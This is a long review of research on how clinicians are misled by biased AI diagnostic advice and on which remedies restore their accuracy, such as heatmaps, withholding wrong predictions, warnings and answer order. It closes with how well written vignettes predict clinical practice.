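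### Checking takes effort and may not settle the diagnosis

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this well because, although the path may have been hard to find, anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit.

The heatmap of the 82-year-old's X-ray can show her doctor that the score is unreliable, but he still won't know whether she has pneumonia. A good model's heatmap is more useful for that, because it can direct him to a cloudy patch that he can examine for himself.

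An explanation can be easier to check if the model reports something a doctor would measure anyway. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, makes this case for software that outlines the bone and measures distances on the image, since a dentist can see and correct errors in the outline. For heart failure, a comparable output would be the width of the heart relative to the chest.

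Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right, and overrely on it when checking is not worth the effort. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. By this reasoning, a clinician has little incentive to act on a heatmap that suggests the model is unreliable. Looking at the heatmap takes seconds, but acting on it means weighing the history, laboratory results and X-ray again without help, in an online survey with up to 18 AI scores.

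*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that effort matters. In the study, 208 non-experts decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click. Participants rated the documents the most useful source of information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also received a written explanation opened the documents less often, although they still turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, participants opened at least one linked outside source only 22% to 28% of the time.

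The Michigan experiment is only a loose parallel, because these clinicians did not have to look for the patient's details, which were already on the screen. For them, the effort was in thinking the case through again. If that effort is the main reason they recovered so little accuracy, they should recover more when researchers pay them for correct answers, and the most in cases that are easy to diagnose unaided. Researchers could also check the time spent on each vignette, since clinicians who took the warning seriously should have spent longer on the biased cases.

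### An explanation can raise trust in any advice

An explanation may also reassure people simply because it is there. A doctor who sees a coloured X-ray may feel they have seen the reasons for the model's score, and trust it more without checking which areas are coloured.

Clinicians tend to report more trust in a model after seeing its explanations. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, a study of software that classifies blood cells, experts said they trusted the model more in 86.7% of evaluations after seeing Grad-CAM maps. The study warns that experts may find a map plausible even if it does not reflect how the network reached its prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM maps at three or more out of five. Six gave lower ratings, and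 their worries included cognitive bias and inaccurate explanations.

Clinicians who say they trust a system more do not always change their decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians used an AI system that recommended sepsis treatments for real past patients. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and improved their view of the system, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. Many clinicians followed part of a recommendation and adjusted or postponed the rest.

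Clinicians who saw the Michigan maps were slightly more accurate than those who didn't, with both the standard model and the biased one. If the maps had only increased trust, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen with the biased one. This is weak evidence that the maps did more than increase trust, since both differences could be due to chance.

The maps could also have had two opposite effects. If 30% of the clinicians misled by the biased score had noticed the strange colour and corrected themselves, the maps would have recovered about 3.4 points. If the maps had also persuaded other clinicians to accept a score they would otherwise have doubted, lowering accuracy by 1.1 points, the net gain would be the 2.3 points that the team observed. The average would show only this net gain. A placebo map, which colours the lungs whatever the model has used, would reveal the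 second effect, because it could increase clinicians' trust in the score but could not help them notice the bias.

### The score may settle the diagnosis first

A doctor can take in a score of 90 for pneumonia faster than a heatmap. After seeing the score, he may look at the X-ray again expecting pneumonia and interpret a faint shadow at the base of the lung as infection. By the time he looks at the heatmap, he has his own reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even if he then learns that the score is worthless, he still sees the shadow, and he may not remember that he would have ignored it without the score.

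The most relevant evidence comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised their accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 88.5%. When surgeons changed their decisions because of the explanation, 31% of the changes were wrong.

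This would be expected if clinicians based most decisions on the prediction, but it would also happen if the heatmaps contained little useful information. In addition, the AI's advice in that study raised accuracy, so explanations had less harm to undo. Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking study of intensive care physicians is more consistent with reliance on the prediction, since nearly all the extra attention to unsafe advice went to the recommendation rather than the explanations.

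If the order of the score and the map matters, clinicians should recover more accuracy when they see the map first, or when they commit to a diagnosis before seeing any AI output. Teaching them to read heatmaps should help less, because they would recognise a bad map only after the score had influenced them.

### The study may have missed a moderate effect

The heatmaps may have helped more than the published comparison can show. The experiment was small, and it averaged accuracy over three diagnoses although only one had a biased score. If the heatmaps helped only with that diagnosis, the average gain of 2.3 points would amount to about 6.9 points on that one, and the answers on the other two would only add noise to the comparison.

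Analyzing only the affected diagnosis would give a better chance of detecting this effect. If the noise is about equal and independent across the three diagnoses, the standard error would rise from about 2.5 points to 4.3, but the effect would triple. The chance of a significant result would then be about one in three, which is still low, compared with one in seven for the published analysis. The share of lost accuracy that the explanations recovered would not change, because the loss on that diagnosis would also triple.

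Counting answers only as right or wrong can hide a partial benefit. Suppose the 82-year-old's doctor would have put her chance of pneumonia at 40% without AI. The biased score moves him to 80%, and the heatmap brings him back to 60%. The heatmap has undone half of the score's effect on his estimate, but if researchers treat anything above 50% as a diagnosis of pneumonia, his answer is still wrong. The ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected dropped from 4 to 3, which suggests that people do react to suspicious maps with this kind of partial doubt. Comparing the clinicians' estimates of likelihood directly would show whether the Michigan maps had the same effect.

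A small sample can explain why the result was not significant, but not why clinicians with heatmaps still lost 9.1 points.

### Would better explanations help?

Jabbour told the University of Michigan's news service that developers need better tools to explain a model's specific decisions in a way clinicians can understand. In The Hospitalist she urged AI researchers to involve clinicians throughout the development of these tools. She also wanted researchers to validate models carefully and find biased behaviour before deployment, so she does not expect explanations alone to solve the problem.

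In The Lancet Digital Health in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against relying on explanations. They wrote that a heatmap marks a region containing both useful and useless information, so the reader has to guess which the model used. People tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used themselves. They concluded that such an explanation cannot show that an individual decision is sound, and that a hospital wanting assurance should test the model thoroughly on many patients. They thought explanations could still help developers examine how a model behaves in general. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* also warns that flaws in explanation techniques threaten both clinicians' duties and patients' rights.

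The argument by Ghassemi and colleagues is strongest for maps that look right. Colour on the lung does not show that a model has found pneumonia there, because the model could equally be responding to a chest drain or a rib. But if the colour lies entirely on the collarbones and spine, a reader has good reason to discard a pneumonia score, even without knowing what the model found there. A map may therefore be able to discredit a single decision, even though it can never confirm one.

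A doctor who discarded every score with a suspicious map would lose some of the benefit of a good model, because the maps can give false alarms. The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested often coloured an irrelevant tag when the network did not depend on it, and Grad-CAM can colour places that the network did not use.

The evidence also limits which explanations could count as "better" in the Michigan team's proposal. A more faithful heatmap, such as the one that Draelos and Carin designed, would have marked the 82-year-old's bones more precisely, but her doctor would still have had to make the same inferences. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, only an explanation that tested for named features led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. That result favours explanations that give a reason in words a clinician uses, such as "age". But the method can test only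 for features that someone has thought to name. A developer who suspected that a model relied on age could test for it before any doctor used the model, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test most of these causes together by keeping the Michigan design and adding more versions of the explanation. They would use only the age-biased pneumonia model, because a rule about colour outside the lungs would not work for heart failure, where the heart itself is relevant. Each clinician would be in one of these arms at random:

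| What the clinician receives | What a result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Score alone | The basis for comparison |
| Score and heatmap | Repeats the Michigan result |
| Score and heatmap, after a short lesson: discard any pneumonia score whose colour lies outside the lungs | A large recovery suggests that clinicians did not know how to read a bad map |
| Score and the sentence "This score depends mainly on the patient's age" | A large recovery suggests that the missing reason was the obstacle |
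| Heatmap first, then the score | A large recovery suggests that the score had settled the diagnosis too early |
| Score and a placebo map that always colours the lungs | Lower accuracy than with the score alone suggests that any map raises trust |

Within each arm, the researchers could promise half of the clinicians a payment for correct answers. If clinicians fail to check because it takes effort, the payment should help most in the arms where the explanation contains a warning.

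Judging by the precision of the Michigan results, a study that measured accuracy across all three diagnoses would need about 350 clinicians per arm to distinguish reliably between two arms whose recovered shares differ by half. If it measured accuracy on pneumonia alone, it would need about 115 per arm, or roughly 700 across all six arms. Both estimates assume that the biased score affects only its own diagnosis.

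Every arm would also need cases with the standard model, to show how many good scores clinicians reject after the lesson. At the end of the survey, clinicians would look at the maps again and say whether each one supported its score. Some might correctly identify the bad maps even though they had diagnosed pneumonia, and more teaching about heatmaps would be of little use to them.

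## Does anything protect clinicians better than an explanation?

In the one experiment that tried it on clinicians, hiding a model's wrong predictions recovered more accuracy than showing heatmaps, but the clinicians then missed more treatments than when they worked alone. Researchers have also tried rewording the advice, warning people about errors, training them, and having them commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. There is less evidence for these remedies, and some of it comes from people with no medical training.

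### Withholding the wrong predictions

A heatmap leaves the wrong score on the screen, so the clinician has to discount it. Selective prediction instead withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and notifies the user. The 82-year-old's doctor would still see scores for heart failure and COPD, but would see "the model defers to you" in place of the pneumonia score.

Developers had mostly tested this idea in simulations. They collected answers from the model and from doctors separately, then used the doctor's answer wherever the model would have deferred. The simulations assumed that a doctor who knows the model has withheld a score makes the same decision she would make without a model. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in their 2025 experiment.

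They recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states, and this time they registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. The team used errors that the model actually made. It produced 135 scores for the 45 real patients, three for each, and the team selected 28 that were nearly all wrong (14 for pneumonia, eight for heart failure and six for COPD). After the baseline cases, 125 clinicians saw every score, while 134 saw the deferral message instead of those 28. The second group had to confirm that a deferral was no evidence for or against the disease before they could continue.

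The table covers only the diseases and patients for which the model's score was in that group of 28.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |
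| Missed diagnoses (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Suppose 100 patients need a drug and another 100 do not. Clinicians working alone would miss 31 of the first group and treat 40 of the second unnecessarily. If they saw the wrong scores, they would miss 41 and treat 55 unnecessarily. Withholding the scores would prevent nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones.

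Withholding the scores restored 5 of the 12 points lost for treatment (about 42%) and 9 of the 10 lost for diagnosis (about 90%). The team had registered diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome, but the paper leads with treatment, on the grounds that treatments are what affect patients. That is reasonable, but it draws attention to the less favourable figure. The significant rise in false negatives also comes from the treatment data, while the 7-point rise in missed diagnoses compared with no AI was not significant.

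Both shares are uncertain. The team compared each AI group with clinicians working alone but published no test comparing the two AI groups, so there is no confidence interval around the 5 or the 9 points.

Compared with working alone, clinicians who saw a deferral made fewer false diagnoses (21% against 28%) but missed more real ones, and their accuracy hardly changed. They seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose a disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the check at the start, and that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. They cite evidence that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so accuracy could recover at a hospital while its patients did worse.

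The exploratory subgroup results are hard to reconcile. Physicians lost 10 points when they saw the wrong scores and recovered only 2 when the scores were withheld, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 and recovered 13. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points and recovered all of them, yet 65 of these 78 clinicians were physicians, the group that recovered least. The team ran no significance tests on these small groups, and chance could easily produce the pattern.

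### The filter knew the answers

The filter in this experiment selected which scores to withhold by comparing them with the patients' true diagnoses, which a deployed system would not have. The team did this to separate the effect of deferral from the quality of the filter. They also made the filter slightly imperfect, so about three of the 28 withheld scores were correct. The 107 scores that clinicians saw were 91% accurate, so roughly ten were wrong.

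A real filter would have to estimate which predictions are wrong, usually from the model's uncertainty. It would let more errors through and withhold more correct scores. Withholding correct scores would also deprive clinicians of useful help. On the predictions that the model mostly got right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% with all the scores and 83% in the selective group.

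Filters that withhold uncertain predictions would be particularly weak against a systematic bias. The Michigan age model's wrong answers were high scores, and a score of 90 doesn't look uncertain. Someone would have to discover the age bias before they could withhold the 82-year-old's score, and by then the hospital could correct the model or stop using it.

The model's own errors also did less damage than the planted ones. The loss on the affected diagnosis was 10 points here, compared with perhaps around 34 in the 2023 experiment. One likely reason is that models tend to fail on difficult cases. Clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time where the model was mostly wrong and 76% of the time elsewhere, so they had fewer right answers to lose. A planted error can affect a patient whom most clinicians would have diagnosed easily.

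### Describing the case instead of giving an instruction

A model's output can also be worded so that it leaves the decision to the clinician. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this against a systematic bias. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to send the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

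One group decided without AI. The others saw output from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the model to suggest the police far more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag stating that the model had marked the call for risk of violence, or no flag.

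The table shows odds ratios for clinicians. A ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference to the decision to call the police.

| Condition | African-American against white | Muslim against religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Biased model, instruction | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |

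At an odds ratio of 1.54, clinicians who called the police for 30 of every 100 white men would do so for about 40 of every 100 African-American men in the same situation. Non-experts reacted much as the clinicians did.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. Flags clearly had less influence than instructions. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, while the same model's flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). The evidence on disparities is weaker, because by a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between instruction and flag is statistically significant for religion but not for race.

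Flags also weakened the unbiased model's advice. Its instructions multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, and its flags by only 1.57. The experiment had no correct answer for each call, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy clinicians gained or lost, or what share of any lost accuracy the flags recovered.

Descriptive output may not be a general remedy. Adam and colleagues compare their flags to risk scores, which indicate a danger without recommending an action. The Michigan models produced such scores, and clinicians' accuracy still fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased models' output.

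### Why sepsis doctors did best with a direct recommendation

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* also predicted that less prescriptive advice would protect doctors, but found the reverse. Its 228 critical care physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each patient, most of which combined a fluid decision with a vasopressor decision. Five sepsis specialists had rated every plan in advance, and a plan counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The advice came from a real model that did well on average but poorly on complex cases like these.

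| Form of the advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, who scored 31.8%. That comparison overstates the benefit, because a physician who ignored the model completely would have scored about 47.1%. The 9-point gain over that baseline was not significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

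The researchers explain the result by what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician chooses a plan one step away from the recommended one. For example, if the model recommends a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid but hold back the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose such neighbouring plans in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI (a difference that could be due to chance), and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Some physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Those who saw several options complained about contradictory suggestions, and many who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead.

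Physicians still relied too much on the single recommendation. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Adapting the advice also helps only if the best plan is close to the recommended one, and with six cases, that may have been partly luck.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Crisis-line participants could only accept or reject the instruction, while the sepsis physicians could follow part of a recommendation and correct the rest. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Clinicians without AI treated the callers equally, so on that measure the biased model could only make their decisions worse. The sepsis physicians chose an optimal plan less than half the time on their own, so any prompt that made them think again had a lot of room to improve their decisions.

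"Less prescriptive" also meant different things in the two studies. Adam's flag was one short statement, quicker to absorb than an instruction and easy to set aside. The sepsis lists gave physicians more to work through, and their warnings to avoid certain plans were still instructions. When the list wrongly warned against a good plan, physicians chose that plan in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

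The choice for a diagnosis such as pneumonia is closer to the crisis line's, because the 82-year-old's doctor can lower his estimate a little but must still either give antibiotics or not.

### Warning people that the AI may be wrong

The best evidence from clinicians on warnings is the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, where showing physicians ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case raised their scores by 7.6 points. The trial did not measure the loss that the warning was meant to repair. If that loss was 14.0 points, as in the same team's earlier trial, the warning recovered a little over half of it, but this is only a guess because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

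The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it showed physicians which cases to doubt. The three language models behind it may be good at spotting an error that a researcher has inserted, but they would help less if they shared the bias, as models trained on similar data might.

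General warnings have had mixed results, and the most detailed experiments tested students and members of the public. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to which of two colours covered more of the image. The AI was systematically biased, misclassifying 10 of 60 samples, always of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

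In the first experiment, which involved 175 university students, those given no information about the AI's accuracy made errors on 29% of the biased samples. The rate was 20% for those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% for those told that 20% were wrong. The researchers recommend emphasising the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

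In the second experiment, 198 people were recruited online, and some of them read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Error rates on the biased samples were about 17% with the statement and 30% without it. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without AI. On the biased samples, the error rate was 32% for the warned group, 35% for the unwarned group, and 4% for people working alone. The warning therefore removed 3 of the 31 percentage points that the biased AI added to the error rate, and the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

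After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute think the warning gave some protection against learning the AI's bias, although the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly here either.

The task required no medical knowledge and was so easy that people working alone almost never failed. Clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure are often unsure, which may make them more willing to defer to a model. Their medical knowledge might also make a warning about age more meaningful to them than a warning about coloured cells.

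### Training

None of these trials compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so they provide no effect size for training. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which found the 14.0-point loss, had all taken a course on AI. Without the course, their loss might have been the same or much larger.

The evidence from students is at an earlier stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised diagnosis with a chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists early about the limits of AI and showing them confidence scores, but says that measuring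 how these scores affect their training would take a dedicated long-term study.

What people see an AI do may matter as much as what they hear about it. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less. According to Sánchez, the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues instead made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and this may have contributed to the very large losses in accuracy that followed. A training session that included some of a model's typical failures would be easy to test.

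### Committing to a diagnosis first

If a score shapes how a doctor reads the rest of the case, writing down her own diagnosis first might protect her better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of order on 70 American physicians using a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

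This favours seeing the AI first, but the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than any group of physicians. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes doctors follow it will raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence about biased models, where the same openness to advice would do harm.

The experiment also revealed a problem with having physicians answer first. They pasted their answers into the chatbot, and its analysis, which was meant to be independent, then tended to match them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had. If a doctor wrongly suspected pneumonia, the AI could repeat her mistake as a second opinion. An image model that never sees the doctor's answer would not have this problem.

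Other studies show that answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't remove overreliance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted images alone before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (9.6 among students), and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study also answered first, and they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the advice from the start, so the losses might have been larger without the initial answer.

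*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who used the AI to build on hypotheses they already had agreed with it more than those who consulted it as they worked. The second group was no less accurate. But only 11 physicians took part, and all three residents were in the second group, so the difference in agreement may come from the physicians rather than the workflow.

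### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who took part | Points lost to wrong advice | Points restored | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (University of Michigan, 2023) | Clinicians | 11.3 | 2.3 | 20% |
| Selective prediction, diagnosis | Clinicians | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Selective prediction, treatment | Clinicians | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Traffic light and benchmark accuracy | Clinicians | Not measured | 7.6 | Unknown |
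| Flag instead of instruction | Clinicians and non-experts | Accuracy not measured | – | Unknown |
| Single recommendation (sepsis) | Clinicians | No significant loss | – | Does not apply |
| General warning (third experiment) | Members of the public | 31 | 3 | 10% |
| Training | Clinicians | 14.0 after training | No untrained group | Unknown |
| Committing first (radiography) | Students and others | 4.8 after committing | No comparison group | Unknown |

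Only the first three rows are close to a like-for-like comparison, because the same research group studied the same three diseases with similar clinicians. Even there, the heatmaps were tested on errors that all went one way, and the filter's access to the true diagnoses may explain much of the gap. Clinicians had to interpret a heatmap to spot an error, whereas the filter identified errors for them.

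The age-biased model would be an awkward case for selective prediction. Even a perfect filter, which withheld only the wrong scores, would leave some high scores that were right by accident. A realistic filter, built by someone who had noticed the age problem, would withhold the pneumonia score from everyone over 80. The 82-year-old would then probably avoid unnecessary antibiotics, but another 82-year-old who did have pneumonia would be at greater risk of going untreated.

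## How well do vignettes predict what clinicians do with real patients?

Written cases poorly predict how often clinicians are right with real patients. They may better predict how much a change, such as adding a biased model, alters clinicians' decisions, but the best evidence for this comes from Swiss voters rather than clinicians.

### Levels and effects

In the Michigan experiment, the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% is a level, and the 11.3 points they lost with the biased model are an effect. Suppose the same clinicians would get only 60% of diagnoses right on a hospital ward, and the biased model would lower that to 48.7%. The vignettes would have overstated the level by 13 points but predicted the effect exactly. Alternatively, the clinicians might get 73% right unaided on the ward but notice most of the model's errors and fall only to 70%, in which case the vignettes would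 have predicted the level but overstated the effect.

A vignette experiment can misstate how accurate clinicians are with real patients and still correctly estimate the model's effect, because it compares two conditions that share the same artificial setting. If working from a written summary lowers every clinician's accuracy by 10 points, with or without the model, the difference between the conditions stays the same. The difference is distorted when something missing from the vignette matters more in one condition. For example, a doctor on the ward can order another test, which would help most when the model had misled him.

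An effect can also carry over in more than one sense. The 11.3-point loss was also 15.5% of the Michigan clinicians' right answers. Their odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) fell from 2.70 to 1.61, so the biased model multiplied the odds by about 0.60. These descriptions agree for clinicians who start at 73.0%, and for nobody else:

| Unaided accuracy in the hospital | Loss if the points carry over | Loss if the share carries over | Loss if the odds ratio carries over |
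|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 points | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |
| 73% | 11.3 points | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |
| 90% | 11.3 points | 13.9 points | 5.7 points |

For hospital clinicians who are right 90% of the time, "the same effect" could therefore mean a loss of 6 points or of 14.

### Doctors, actors and medical records

To check a vignette against practice, researchers need to see what a doctor does with a patient whose illness the researchers chose in advance. They usually send an unannounced standardised patient, a person trained to present a scripted illness at the clinic, whom the doctor believes is a real patient.

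Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, sent actors posing as patients to 20 physicians at two US Veterans Affairs clinics. The actors presented eight cases, a simple and a complex version each of low back pain, diabetes, COPD and coronary artery disease. Several weeks later the physicians answered written vignettes of the same cases. The team scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the medical records of the visits against the same checklist of recommended care. Scores averaged 76.2% for the actors' reports, 71.0% for the vignettes and 65.6% for the records.

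Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, repeated an earlier comparison of three ways to measure quality of care, this time with 116 physicians at four sites, two of them private. Physicians scored 73% when assessed by standardized patients (actors presenting as patients), 68% on vignettes and 63% when assessed from medical records, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004). The three methods ranked in the same order at every site, for every type of case and at every level of training.

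In both studies, physicians' scores on the vignettes were within about 5 points of their scores with the actors. They did slightly better in the clinic, perhaps because doctors do some things by routine and don't think to write them down.

These scores combine questions, examinations, tests, diagnosis and treatment, so a close match between them doesn't show that a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia correctly on paper would do so in the clinic. The 2000 study claims only that vignettes can measure the quality of care that a group of physicians provides, and a group average can be accurate even if many individual predictions aren't. Suppose five of ten doctors would order a chest X-ray only on paper, and the other five only in the clinic. Both methods would give a rate of 50%, but the vignette would mispredict what each doctor does in the clinic.

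Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) object to comparing average scores because opposite errors can cancel out. For their systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, they searched the literature up to August 2004 and found only four reports that compared written cases with disguised patients. In one, 25 general practitioners in the Dutch city of Maastricht managed a urinary tract infection. They performed an average of 10.04 of 24 listed actions with the disguised patient and reported 9.88 on paper. These averages nearly matched because the doctors understated on paper how many obligatory actions they performed and overstated the optional and superfluous ones.

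In another of the four, 30 Canadian pharmacists erred in the opposite direction. They tended to report the right actions on paper whether or not they had taken them with the disguised customer. They reported 20% to 70% of the wrong actions they had taken, depending on the action. Hrisos and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the pharmacists chose answers from a list, while the Maastricht doctors wrote their own. *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality* also warns that multiple-choice questions can prompt physicians and overstate their performance, though it cites fields in which such questions proved accurate.

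The Michigan survey also used a closed format. It named the three diseases, which reminded every clinician to consider COPD, including those who would not have thought of it on a ward. This probably raised accuracy, but it should have distorted the effect of the biased model less, because clinicians saw the same three names with and without AI.

A third report, on preventive care such as asking about smoking, found a wider gap than the main Veterans Affairs comparison. Physicians carried out 61.7% of the recommended steps with the actors but listed 48.3% on paper. The fourth report was the 2000 study itself. Hrisos and colleagues judged the evidence on clinicians' accounts of their own behaviour inconclusive.

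### Where clinicians do less than they say

The American physicians did a little more in the clinic than in the vignettes. In poorer health systems, clinicians usually do less in the clinic than in vignettes, sometimes far less. Researchers call this the know-do gap. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of work in low- and middle-income countries, reports it in most of the studies that paired vignettes with disguised patients.

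Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. In an interview, each practitioner heard about a sick two-year-old and said what he would ask, examine and prescribe. Within two months, a man posing as the child's father came to the clinic with the same story. The team randomly chose whether he described diarrhoea or pneumonia.

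In two other studies, trained staff watched health workers treat real children. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,212 visits to 852 workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* covered community health workers in Ethiopia.

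| Study | Action | Said they would, or knew to | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanan and colleagues | Give oral rehydration salts for diarrhoea | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Mohanan and colleagues | Give potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Clarke-Deelder and colleagues | Give fluids for dehydration | 77% | 51% |
| Clarke-Deelder and colleagues | Give an antimalarial drug for malaria | 87% | 76% |
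| Ethiopia | Ask about cough or fast breathing | 76.0% | 47.3% |
| Ethiopia | Ask about diarrhoea | 84.0% | 41.3% |
| Ethiopia | Ask about blood in the stool | 32.0% | 42.6% |

People tend to perform better when they are being watched, so the gaps in Ethiopia and the three other African countries may be wider than the table shows. The difference in the last row is in the opposite direction, but it could be due to chance.

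Mohanan and colleagues report a much smaller gap for pneumonia. In the interview, 11.8% of practitioners prescribed drugs without an antibiotic, compared with 14.8% in the clinic. But these figures leave out the practitioners who prescribed nothing, 4.7% in the interview and 21.0% in the clinic. When they are included, 83.5% of practitioners said they would give an antibiotic and 64.2% gave one, a gap of 19 points. Some of that gap may reflect good judgment, because the child was not in the room and a third of the practitioners asked the father to bring him in.

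The three-country study's vignette and patient results for pneumonia also match less closely than the overall figures suggest. Across the whole sample, 75% of workers recommended an antibiotic in the vignette, and 74% of the children with pneumonia or another severe chest infection received one. The second figure includes Nigeria, where 40% of these children got antibiotics but workers had no pneumonia vignette. In Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 81% and 72% of workers recommended antibiotics in the vignette, but workers gave them to 95% and 81% of these children.

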